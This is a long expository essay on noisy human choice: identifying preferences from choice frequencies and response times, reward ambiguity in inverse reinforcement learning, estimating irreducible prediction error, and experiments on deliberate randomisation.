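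In *Time will tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer state the general result that no set of choice frequencies reveals which of two options a person prefers if the analyst assumes only that the noise averages out to zero. They note that specialists have long known this but rarely say it. Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming symmetric noise, which means that an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. Under that assumption, the option the person chooses more often is always the one they prefer.

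Symmetry can fail for a reason as ordinary as day-to-day changes in a person's appetite for risk. In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, and their appetite for risk varies evenly over a range. They take the certain dollar 60% of the time, yet the gamble has a slightly higher average utility, because it looks far better than the dollar on bold days and only a little worse on cautious days.

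### Noise inside a valuation

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) examines what happens when tastes fluctuate like this and people also make mistakes in acting on them. In the main example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. They value x dollars at x^α, where α is their appetite for risk. They prefer the certain $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when it is above 1. Their α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, averaging 0.9, so they are cautious on average and on 60% of occasions. They choose by the logit formula, so they sometimes take the option they like less at that moment.

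With either source of noise alone, the person would choose the certain $5 more often than the gamble. If their taste fluctuated but they made no mistakes, they would take the gamble 40% of the time. If α were fixed at 0.9 and they only made mistakes, they would take it about 43% of the time. Bhatia and Loomes calculate that with both sources of noise, the person takes the gamble 53% of the time, and so looks like someone who enjoys risk.

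This happens because the valuation is nonlinear. When the person feels cautious, the value of the $5 exceeds that of the gamble by at most 0.66, and such small differences produce many mistakes. Mistakes are rare when the person feels bold, because the gamble's value is then higher by up to 3. So although the errors and the fluctuations in α are both symmetric, together they push the choices towards the gamble.

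Differences in noise can also distort comparisons between people. Suppose a man takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman 47%. If his tastes fluctuate and hers don't, these figures imply an average α of about 0.90 for him and 0.95 for her, so he is the more cautious of the two even though he gambles more often. Bhatia and Loomes list many published findings about risk (on sex, age, stress, time pressure and brain activity) that rest on such comparisons. They show only that a difference in noise could have produced each finding, not that any of them is wrong.

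A full statistical model does not help if it leaves out one of the two sources of noise. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both sources and fitted a model that allowed only for mistakes. It underestimated the caution of very cautious people and made people who were risk-neutral or mildly risk-seeking look cautious. A model that included both sources gave estimates close to the true values.

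Estimates of patience can be distorted in a similar way. Apesteguia and Ballester prove in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences* that, in standard random utility models, a more impatient person may be more likely to pick the later of two payments. To fix this, they treat the person's degree of patience as random instead of adding randomness to the value of each option.

### What the time taken to choose reveals

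An observer might be able to tell the cyclist's two kinds of morning apart by how long the decision takes. Cycling is only slightly better on a dry morning, so the cyclist may have to think about it, whereas on a wet morning one look out of the window is enough to decide. *Time will tell* uses decision times to recover preferences without assuming how the noise is distributed.

The method assumes that the further apart two options seem at the moment of choice, the faster the person decides. Psychologists have documented this pattern for over a century in tasks with a correct answer, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The analyst needs to know only that a larger difference never makes people slower, not how much faster it makes them.

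Let p be the share of occasions on which the person chooses X. Let F_X(t) be the share of the X choices that they make within t seconds, and F_Y(t) the same for Y. The theorem is that X is at least as good as Y on average if

(1 − p) · F_Y(t) ≤ p · F_X(t) for every t

The left side is the share of all occasions on which the person has chosen Y by time t, and the right side is the same share for X. X must therefore be level or ahead among the choices made by any deadline, though Y choices may still be somewhat quicker. Suppose the person chooses X 70% of the time and Y 30%, and makes 40% of the X choices and 80% of the Y choices within two seconds. By that deadline, the person has chosen X on 28% of all occasions and Y on 24%, so X is ahead.

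The proof rests on a standard way of writing an average. Let D be the difference in value, X minus Y, at the moment of choice. Then

average of D = ∫₀^∞ [ P(D > v) − P(D < −v) ] dv

Because larger differences give faster choices, each v corresponds to a deadline. The person chooses X before that deadline when D is above v, and Y before it when D is below −v. If the person chooses X at least as often as Y before every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

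Suppose the commuter takes 8/v seconds to choose when the two options differ in value by v. They take four seconds to choose the bicycle, when it is better by 2, and one second to choose the bus, when it is better by 8. Within the first two seconds, they choose the bus in 30% of cases and the bicycle in none. The condition fails, so the analyst cannot conclude that cycling is better from the fact that the commuter chooses it 70% of the time.

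But the analyst can't conclude that the bus is better either, because the bicycle is ahead at any deadline over four seconds. The times show that the wet-morning difference is larger than the dry-morning one, but not by how much. If the bus led by only 4 on wet mornings, the average would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.2, and cycling would be better. To learn more from the times, the analyst would have to know how speed depends on the difference. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) generalises this by working out which features of a hidden distribution response times can reveal under different assumptions about that relationship.

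Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including the logit, meet the response-time condition for the option that is truly better. So do data from drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. An analyst who believes in the logit model can therefore check response times and still identify the better option if the model is right, while avoiding a false conclusion if it is wrong.

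The same reasoning applies to a group. If 70 colleagues slightly prefer one office and 30 strongly prefer another, a vote selects the first, although moving to the second might do more good in total. Quick votes from the 30 could indicate how strongly they prefer the second office, but only if people who generally decide fast or slowly are spread similarly across the two groups.

### How well the method predicts

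To test the idea on real choices, researchers have used response times to predict decisions that they had not yet looked at. Alós-Ferrer explains the approach in the magazine EU Research with an experiment on snacks. If someone prefers both Hershey's and Mars to M&M's, those preferences don't show which of the two they would pick. But if they choose Hershey's over M&M's quickly and Mars over M&M's slowly, they probably like Hershey's more than Mars.

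"Quickly" needs a careful definition because response times vary as much as choices do. For each snack, the published method finds the time by which the person has chosen it over M&M's on half of all occasions, including those on which they choose M&M's. If the noise is symmetric, the difference between the two options exceeds its true value exactly half the time. The measured time is therefore also how long a choice takes when the difference equals its true value. Suppose this time is 1.2 seconds for Hershey's and 2 seconds for Mars. The method then predicts Hershey's.

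On the snack data, 81% of such predictions were correct. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried the method on two sets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of the new choices in one set and 72% in the other. The standard methods, which fit a particular utility function and noise distribution, reached at most 60% and 59%. To predict how *often* people would choose each option, the method needs the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair of options. Under that assumption, it predicted these frequencies no better than the standard methods did.

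These are good results, but they don't test the theorem about skewed noise. That theorem doesn't always give an answer, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note, so they assumed symmetric noise to get a prediction for every pair. Under that assumption the majority choice is correct by definition, and the method would count the commuter as a keen cyclist. The scores also measure how well the method predicts choices, not how well it identifies the option that is better for the person.

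### When speed has other causes

Response times vary for many reasons besides the strength of a preference, and some of these are harmless. *Time will tell* proves that if a noisy connection or inattention adds delays unrelated to which option the person favours, the condition still holds whenever it would have held without those delays.

Response times can mislead when something speeds up one option in particular. Suppose the commuter cycles out of habit. On dry mornings they pick up the helmet without thinking, in one second. On wet mornings they have to override the habit, and take four seconds to settle on the bus. The bicycle is then ahead at every deadline, by 70% to 0% after one second and by 70% to 30% after four. This meets the theorem's condition, so the analyst becomes confident in a conclusion that was doubtful without response times, that cycling is better on average, when it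 is still worse by 1.

Reading time could have a similar effect if one option has a longer description, and so could the time needed to work out the consequences of an unfamiliar option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer acknowledge that separating these delays from the time spent weighing the options will be difficult outside the laboratory.

Response times don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either. A person who always takes the option that seems worse, and does so fastest when it seems much worse, would make the same choices at the same speeds as someone with the opposite values who takes the option that seems better. The method excludes the first person by assuming that people take the option with the higher value at that moment. So it relies on normative assumptions too, but researchers can test one of its assumptions, the link between difficulty and speed, in tasks where they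 know the right answer, whereas nobody can observe the distribution of noise in a person's values. The link is much less certain for choices about jobs or medical treatment than for choices about snacks.

### Rewards that unfold over time

When a person's actions affect the situations they face later, even an analyst who knows the noise model exactly can't recover the reward from behaviour in one environment.

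Suppose a person decides every night whether to go to bed early or stay up late. An early night means waking up rested, and a late one means waking up tired. They follow the logit formula, count each day's rewards at 0.9 of the previous day's, and go to bed early 88% of the time. An early night must then be worth 2 more than a late one in total (since 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88). But the 2 could come from the evening itself, from the following day, or from a mixture of the two:

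| What the person cares about | Early night compared with late night, on the night itself | Value of being rested next day | Early nights at home | Early nights when late ones have no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes going to bed early | +2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Only wants to be rested | 0 | 2.2 | 88% | 50% |
| Loves late nights, hates being tired | −7 | 10 | 88% | 0.1% |

In each row, the value on the night plus 0.9 times the value of being rested comes to 2, so all three people behave the same way at home. In the last column, they are on a holiday where they can sleep in, so they wake up rested either way, and their behaviour differs considerably.

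Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general rule. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and change the reward for taking action a there to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what it might be, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The added part is called a shaping term. It pays the person Φ for arriving in a situation and charges them for it in advance, on the step before, so that no action gains or loses overall. Going from the first row to the third means setting Φ to 10 for being rested and 0 for being tired. Kang credits two earlier papers, by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and by Cao and colleagues in 2021, with proving that nothing else is left undetermined. If two rewards produce the same behaviour in the same environment under this noise model, they differ by a shaping term.

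Shaping terms don't matter to a machine that only has to imitate a person in their usual circumstances, but they do when circumstances change. Predicting the effects of change is a main reason economists estimate such models. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used Danish car owners' behaviour under very high taxes on new cars to predict what they would do under lower taxes, which Denmark had hardly ever tried.

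Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the fixed action is replacement, whose cost the analyst specifies in advance. The logit formula gives the difference in total value between each action and the fixed one. The known reward of the fixed action then determines the value of each situation, and subtracting the expected future value from an action's total value leaves its immediate reward. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is correct for behaviour in the same environment, but forecasts for a different environment are reliable only if the fixed reward is true. If the analyst sets the reward for a late night to zero whether the person is rested or tired, the method will return the first row of the table for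 all three people, and its forecast for the holiday will be badly wrong for two of them.

Machine-learning researchers have tried assuming instead that rewards depend only on the situation, not the action, which would select the second row. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method in which one model learns to imitate the person while another learns to tell the imitation from the person's actual behaviour. This method separates the reward from the shaping term only if the reward depends only on the situation, each action's outcome is certain, the situations are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

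Watching the person in a second environment is more informative. A few weeks of holiday behaviour would tell the three people in the table apart and, in this small example, determine the reward up to an added constant. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour across a sufficiently rich set of environments determines the reward in general, up to an added constant and the choice of units. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this remedy does not extend to their own problem. A person with the opposite values and a reversed planner would go to bed early just as often as the real one in every environment.

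## How irreducible error is estimated

The tea drinker's irreducible error was easy to state because the example gave the long-run frequency of tea. Researchers with real data have to estimate it, often from a few answers per question, to judge how much a model could still improve. If a model gets 30% of choices wrong and the best possible predictor would get 28% wrong, there is little left to learn from the recorded features. If the best possible predictor would get only 10% wrong, most of the model's errors come from patterns in those features that it has not learned.

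### Asking the same question twice

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask people the same question again. Retest agreement, the share of answers they repeat, is easy to mistake for the prediction ceiling. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p each time, and the first answer doesn't influence the second. The answers match if both are A or both are B:

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

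Someone who independently picks A over B 90% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. But a forecaster who always predicts A is right 90% of the time. The person's own earlier answer is a worse predictor because it is sometimes B. So a model that predicts this person with 85% accuracy is still below the 90% ceiling, even though it does better than the retest.

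For a single question with two options, turning the formula round gives the ceiling:

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

When people split 90/10 on a single question, their agreement is 82% and the formula correctly gives a ceiling of 90%. Over a set of questions, however, the average agreement doesn't determine the ceiling. People might split 90/10 on every question, or they might answer 64% of the questions the same way every time and choose at random between two options on the other 36%, which also produces an agreement of 82% (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5). Random choices can't be predicted better than half the time, so in the second case the ceiling is 82% too. In general, the ceiling lies between the agreement and the value from the formula. Asking a third time wouldn't narrow this range, because all three answers match 73% of the time in both cases. Asking a fourth time would help, because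 all four answers match 65.6% of the time in the first case and 68.5% in the second.

This problem does not arise under the squared penalty. The lowest average penalty on a question is p(1 − p), and the chance that two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). The irreducible error is therefore exactly half the rate of disagreement, whatever the mix of questions. At 82% agreement, the error is 0.09. The tea drinker's choices on two mornings differ 37.5% of the time, which gives 0.1875 again.

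These estimates assume that the two answers are independent and that nothing changes between them. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes their noise look smaller than it is. If their views change before the retest, agreement falls, even if each answer was predictable when they gave it. Survey researchers therefore must choose the gap between interviews carefully.

### When repetitions differ

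Neuroscientists face the same difficulties when they estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach when predicting recordings of brain activity. They usually score a model by the correlation between its predictions and the recording. If the brain's response to a stimulus and the noise have equal variance, two recordings of the same response correlate at 0.5, but a perfect model of the response correlates with each recording at √0.5, or 0.71. Using 0.5 as the ceiling therefore sets it too low, which is the same mistake as using 82% as the ceiling in the retest.

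Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out what several common estimators measure. They checked their formulas on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and compared the patterns with three real datasets. One estimator correlates each recording with the average of the others. In the example above, with four long recordings and a true ceiling of 0.71, it gives 0.61, which is too low because the average of the other three still contains noise. Another estimator includes the recording in the average and gives 0.79, which is too high because it partly compares the recording with itself.

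The upper and lower estimates no longer bracket the true ceiling if the underlying response changes from one recording to the next. People who watch the same film respond to it differently, and averaging across them cancels differences that a model fitted to each person could predict. Both estimates then settle below the true ceiling. In the simulations, the upper estimate was already too low with about eight recordings. Noise that several recordings share raises every estimate, because the estimators treat it as part of the response. In a retest, remembering an earlier answer also raises the estimate.

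Maier and colleagues warn that differences between recordings can also arise within one person, for instance because an image is familiar the second time. The data don't determine how large this effect is, because many combinations of signal and noise with different true ceilings produce the same estimates. They recommend reporting a range when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. A model that scores 0.4 against a ceiling of at least 0.6 has achieved between 40% and 67% of what is possible.

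### Averaging many answers to each problem

If many people have answered the same problems, an analyst can build a lookup table with one row per problem and predict the average answer in each row. Under the squared penalty, no model that knows only the problem can beat the true averages, so the table's error on new answers estimates the irreducible error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use it to define the completeness of a theory, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive rule that the theory delivers:

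completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lookup table's error)

Suppose the tea drinker's record includes sleep, but a theory ignores it and predicts a 75% chance of tea every morning. The theory's average penalty is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a naive rule that always predicts 50% and 0.12 for a table with one row for good nights and one for bad nights. The theory achieves 0.0625 of the possible 0.13 reduction in penalty, so its completeness is 48%, and a better theory could roughly double the improvement using the same record. If the record left out sleep, the table would have a single row and the same theory would be 100% complete.

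Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries, the students named the guaranteed amount they considered equally good. The naive rule predicts that this amount will equal the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory, with one adjustable number for risk appetite, was 11% complete. Prospect theory, which also allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, was 95% complete.

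They also asked people online to imitate a fair coin by typing strings of eight heads or tails, then predicted the eighth entry from the first seven. The final data contained 21,975 strings from 471 people. The best existing theory, which assumes that people switch between heads and tails too often, was 14% complete.

| | Naive error | Best theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
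| Value of a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Eighth "coin flip" | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

This contrast is not visible in the raw errors alone. Prospect theory typically misses an answer by about 8 units of money, yet no rule based on the lottery alone could do much better. The coin flips are nearly unpredictable, but the theory for them misses most of the little structure they contain. For example, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), an earlier version of this work, reports that people typed heads 60% of the time after tails, heads, tails. Standard machine-learning methods came close to the lookup table using features that researchers had already identified. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suspect that the theories combine roughly the right features in the wrong way.

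The error left by a model with 95% completeness can include stable differences between people as well as noise within each person. The lottery table gives one average for everybody, so its error includes every stable difference in how cautious the students are. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and built a table for each group, the error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a smaller test set and both are uncertain by several units.

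Prospect theory also has four adjustable numbers, which Fudenberg and colleagues fitted to answers from the same students. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) reused the Zurich data but took these numbers from published estimates. With those estimates, prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness on average.

### How far the table is from the floor

A lookup table would reach the irreducible error only with unlimited data. In a row with m answers, their average differs from the true average by a random amount, which increases the expected squared error by 1/m of that row's noise. The table's expected error is therefore an upper bound on the irreducible error.

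The lottery table has about 160 answers per row, and its excess is only about 0.4. The coin-flip table has 128 rows, one for each possible run of seven flips, and about 155 strings per row. Its excess is about 0.0016, which is small compared with the table's error of 0.2441 but more than a quarter of the 0.0059 gap between that error and the error from pure guessing. Subtracting the excess lowers the floor to about 0.2425 and the theory's completeness from 14% to about 11%.

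Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that this excess was below 0.0001 for the coin flips. But they calculated it from how much the table's error varied between ten portions of the data, which doesn't measure how far its entries are from the true frequencies.

A lookup table also needs the same situation to occur many times. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, says that this rules it out for most data from outside the laboratory, where analysts instead use the error of a flexible machine-learning model. That error is also an upper bound on the irreducible error, since a better model or more data might lower it. Analysts use neural networks fitted to large sets of choices to estimate this bound.

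### From a few answers to a minimum error

Some datasets contain several people's answers to each item, but too few to fill a reliable table. Analysts can then estimate the entropy of the answers and convert it to a minimum error with an inequality that Robert Fano published in 1961. Let K be the number of possible answers, e the probability that a guess is wrong, and h(e) the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Then

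H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

The right side is the most uncertainty that can remain when a guess is wrong with probability e. It consists of the uncertainty about whether the guess is right and, when it is wrong, the uncertainty about which of the other K − 1 answers is correct. Any e that makes the right side smaller than H is therefore impossible.

With two options, log₂(K − 1) is zero, so h(e) must be at least the tea drinker's 0.81 bits. This means an error of at least 25%, which is the true minimum. With more options, the bound is usually loose. Suppose people label a text with one of seven emotions, and 60% choose joy, 20% surprise and 20% neutral. The entropy is 1.37 bits, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 23%. The true minimum is 40%, because the best guess is joy. The bound is lower because the same entropy could come from one label with 77% of the answers and six others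 that share the rest equally.

An analyst who knows the label probabilities can skip the inequality and subtract the largest probability from 1 to get the irreducible error. Either way, a few answers give only a poor estimate of the probabilities.

Suppose annotators are evenly split between two labels, and three of them label each text. They all agree on a quarter of the texts, where the entropy of their answers is zero. On the rest they split two to one, which gives 0.92 bits. The average is 0.69 bits, although the true entropy is 1. The estimated minimum error is even further off, at 25% instead of 50%. Small samples make people look more consistent than they are, because chance makes their answers more lopsided than the underlying probabilities. For n answers, the entropy estimate is too low by about

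(K − 1) / (2n · ln 2) bits

where K now counts only the labels that people really use for the item. With three answers and five such labels, this is about 1 bit.

Using the same answers to estimate the ceiling and to test a model against it creates another error. In the evenly split example, the majority label matches the three answers it came from 75% of the time on average, but it matches a fourth annotator's answer only 50% of the time. An analyst who took 75% as the ceiling would conclude that a perfect model, which scores 50% on new answers, could still improve a lot. A model trained on the test answers could instead appear to beat the ceiling. Analysts can address this by estimating the ceiling from some annotators and testing on others, but with three annotators that leaves two for the estimate and one for the test.

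### Emotion labels as a worked case

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.41 annotators per text. With the labels grouped into seven categories, a widely available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 38.8% of texts. Inoshita asked what share of this error was irreducible, calculated as the minimum possible error divided by the classifier's error.

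The raw label frequencies put the irreducible share of the classifier's error at about 0.52. Estimators that correct for the small number of labels gave between 0.90 and 1.03. A further adjustment assumed that each annotator sometimes answers at random, at a rate estimated from the whole dataset, and removed the labels that probably came from carelessness. Applying it to the raw frequencies lowered the share to 0.38. A better model could remove more than half of the classifier's errors if the share is 0.38, but almost none if it is 0.90 or above.

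A share of 1.03 is impossible, since it would mean the classifier beats the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats such a value as a sign that the estimated minimum is too high, that the classifier has seen the test labels, or that the two figures come from different scoring rules.

The only claim that survived all the checks is that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible, which is about 13 wrong labels in every 100, compared with the classifier's 39. To pass, a claim had to hold for the most cautious estimator and at the cautious end of the statistical uncertainty. The percentage applies only to this classifier. The language model GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 52.6% of the texts, so the same estimated minimum error that made up 38% of the main classifier's error made up only 28.5% of GPT-4o-mini's.

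Removing careless labels makes the lower bound safer, but it also changes what the bound measures. Nobody can predict random slips, so they limit how accurately a model can predict the next label, but they matter much less to someone who wants to know what annotators think of the text.

Estimates of the irreducible share also varied widely for other judgments, from 0.36 to 0.67 for an irony classifier and from 0.41 to 0.64 for an offensive-language classifier. Having more annotators narrows the range of estimates. For the minimum error, the range was about half as wide in a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text as in a four-category version of GoEmotions.

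### Reading a floor off a learning curve

A model's error usually falls as it gets more data, quickly at first and then more slowly. An analyst can fit a curve such as

error(n) = E + A · n^(−α)

where n is the amount of data, and take the constant E, which the curve approaches but never reaches, as the irreducible error.

This works well for the coin-flip table because the excess error from small samples is, in theory, proportional to 1/n, so α is 1. Fudenberg and colleagues report an error of 0.2458 with half the strings and 0.2441 with all of them. Halving the data doubles the excess, so the excess with all the data equals the difference between these two errors, 0.0017, and the floor is 0.2424. This is very close to the 0.2425 calculated from the number of strings per row. The fitted curve also implies an error of 0.2594 with a tenth of the data, and the actual error was 0.2592.

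For most models, nobody knows α in advance, so small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimated floor. Suppose a model's error is 1.20, then 1.00 with ten times the data and 0.90 with a hundred times. The second tenfold increase reduces the error by half as much as the first, which gives a fitted floor of 0.80. A last measurement of 0.91 would give a floor of 0.84, and 0.89 would give 0.76.

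Even a perfect fit gives only the lowest error that one kind of model can reach. In the coin-flip data, a table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips has an error of 0.2464. The table has just eight rows, so more strings would barely improve it, and its curve levels off well above 0.2424. The difference comes from learnable structure that the table can't represent.

A plateau in a language model's prediction error can be mistaken for the irreducible error. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. The measure is loss, the average negative log probability that a model gave to each next token, or word fragment. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It fell only slowly in the following years, and anyone who had taken this plateau for the floor would have estimated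 it at about 0.9. By November 2026, OpenAI had models below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Cotra and Denain plot the loss against release date, and successive models differ in more than the amount of data, so these figures don't test any particular fitted constant. Measurement may also have affected the shape of the curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions the small sample and a possible change in how the models split text into tokens, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. The figures do show that a long plateau can reflect the methods of the time. OpenAI says it does not know the inherent entropy of its data.

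Maier and colleagues found a related problem in neuroscience. A common procedure predicts one person's brain activity from that of a growing number of other people, then uses a curve that flattens exponentially to extrapolate the score to an unlimited number of people. They show that this curve approaches its limit too quickly and ignores the errors from fitting more predictors to limited data. Both flaws make the estimated ceiling too low, which may explain why published models often score above it.

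### Bounds from above and below

The methods err in different directions, so they are more useful together than separately.

| Method | Estimate of the irreducible error | What can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Retest with two options | A range, such as 10% to 18% wrong guesses at 82% agreement | Memory lowers both ends, and changes of mind raise them |
| Lookup table or flexible model, tested on new answers | From above | Overlap between the training and test answers |
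| Raw label frequencies or entropy from a few answers | From below | Corrections for small samples can overshoot |
| Constant of a learning curve | Could be too high or too low | The wrong curve, or a model that can't represent the pattern |

The last error a model reached on new data is a safer upper bound on irreducible error than the constant term of its learning curve. For the GoEmotions labels, the best classifier Inoshita tested was wrong 38.2% of the time, so the irreducible error lies between about 13% and 38%. Better models could lower the upper bound, and more annotators per text could raise the lower bound.

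Any such range applies only to the features available to the predictor. A retest holds constant everything stable about a person, whether or not anyone recorded it. A model given only the person's age and sex therefore has a higher minimum error than the retest indicates, while a model also given data on how the person slept before each answer may have a lower one.

The estimate also depends on which people and questions the data cover. In the kitchen where 75 colleagues always drink tea and 25 always drink coffee, each person makes the same choice every time, but two people picked at random choose the same drink only 62.5% of the time. Inoshita's minimum likewise applies to a random member of one pool of annotators, so a model given the annotator's identity could achieve a lower error.

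The choice of questions matters just as much. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play simple games in which each player picks one of three moves without seeing the other's. The theory was 68% complete for games without an obviously inferior move and 97% complete for games in which one move looked much better than the others.

Finally, how close a theory seems to the floor depends on the scoring rule. The theory that ignores the tea drinker's sleep is 48% complete under the squared penalty, but 71% complete if we count wrong guesses. If we measure in bits, as Cueva (2026) proposes in *Theory as Data Compression*, it achieves 44% of the possible compression of the record. The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right answer. For the person who picks A 90% of the time, it is 90% if the target is a single answer and 97% if the target is the majority of three. An accuracy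 of 93% would therefore be impossible in the long run for a single answer, but would leave room for improvement for the majority.

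## Experiments on why people answer the same question differently

A retest shows how often people change their answers, but not why. Economists and psychologists have three main explanations:

- Tastes may change. People pick what they want at the time, but their mood, attention or circumstances alter what they want.
- People may make mistakes. Their tastes stay the same, but the brain compares options imprecisely, so they sometimes pick the one they like less.
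- People may want variety. Their tastes stay the same and they vary their answers on purpose, because a mixture suits them better than either option alone.

Standard theory gives people no reason to deliberately vary their choice between two gambles. If a person maximises expected utility, a coin flip between the gambles is worth the average of the two values, so it can't beat the better gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use a model in which a person has several standards for valuing a gamble and goes by whichever gives the lowest figure. Suppose option A is worth $2 and option B $3 by one standard, while A is worth $3 and B $2 by another. The person then values each option at $2. A coin flip between them is worth more than $2 by both standards, so the person would rather flip.

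The explanations lead to different predictions about repeated questions:

| | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row | Paying for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes | Answers can differ | Same answer | Never |
| Mistakes | Answers can differ, especially when the values are close | Same answer | Possible |
| Deliberate variety | Answers can differ | Answers can differ | Possible |

The predictions for questions repeated back to back assume that moods last longer than a few seconds and that people don't rethink a question they have just answered.

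### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tested these predictions on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, students chose between a lottery with an even chance of paying $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer one that paid between $1.60 and $2.80.

In the first part of the session, the students answered ten such questions three times each, with other questions in between and no warning that any would come back. They also saw each question a fourth time, with the extra option of paying 5 cents to have the computer flip a coin to choose a lottery for them. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and knew in advance that they would. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so a student who simply wanted the better lottery had no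 reason to choose different lotteries when a question was repeated.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva called hard, because neither lottery was obviously better. Hardly anyone switched on an easy question, such as a choice between $4.25 for certain and a lottery that paid less than $1 three times out of four and $4.80 otherwise.

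The figures of 90% and 71% count anyone who switched at least once, so they depend on the number of hard questions. On a typical hard question, knowing about the repeats made little difference: an average of 46% of students switched when the repeats were far apart and 41% when they came in a row. About 61% of students switched in both parts of the experiment, which is consistent with deliberately varying their answers. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, which fits changing tastes or mistakes, and 6% never switched.

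In addition, 29% of students paid for the coin flip at least once. Changing tastes can't explain this, because at any moment one lottery is at least as good as the other and the flip costs money.

At the end, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had switched answers in the part with immediate repeats. Two assistants who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the replies and agreed on those of 52 students who had switched. Of these students, 79% said they had switched on purpose and 12% said they had changed their minds. Nobody described switching as a mistake. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging or spreading risk. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

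Smaller experiments, in which students knew that the same question would appear three times, gave similar results. Half of 26 students changed their answer to a lottery question with ten times the stakes, where they could win up to $45. When the choice was between sooner and later payments, 34% of 47 students changed their answer. When it was between an equal split of money and a larger but very unequal one, 42% of 57 did.

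These results are good evidence that many people vary their answers on purpose when they know a question will be repeated. They are weaker evidence that people *prefer* a mixture, because a deliberate choice can still be a mistake. Another student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." Mixing two lotteries can't raise the average payout above that of the better one, so this student may have misunderstood the odds.

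Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their conclusion depends on assuming that tastes don't shift between identical questions asked in a row, a few seconds apart. If they do, changing tastes would explain the switching too. The speed of the answers gives this assumption some support. On hard questions, the students typically took seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each repeat. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click, so they don't seem to have weighed up the lotteries again.

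### Hard questions and close questions

Agranov and Ortoleva also claimed that people switch because a question is hard, not because the two options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). In the original experiment, the average payouts of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens on hard questions and by at least 15 on easy ones (a token was worth 5 cents). The hard questions were therefore also the close ones, so no statistical analysis of these data could cleanly separate the two explanations.

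The confound came from how Agranov and Ortoleva selected the questions. They ran a pilot and classed a question as hard if people split evenly on it and took a long time to answer. But people also split evenly and answer slowly when two options are nearly equal in value.

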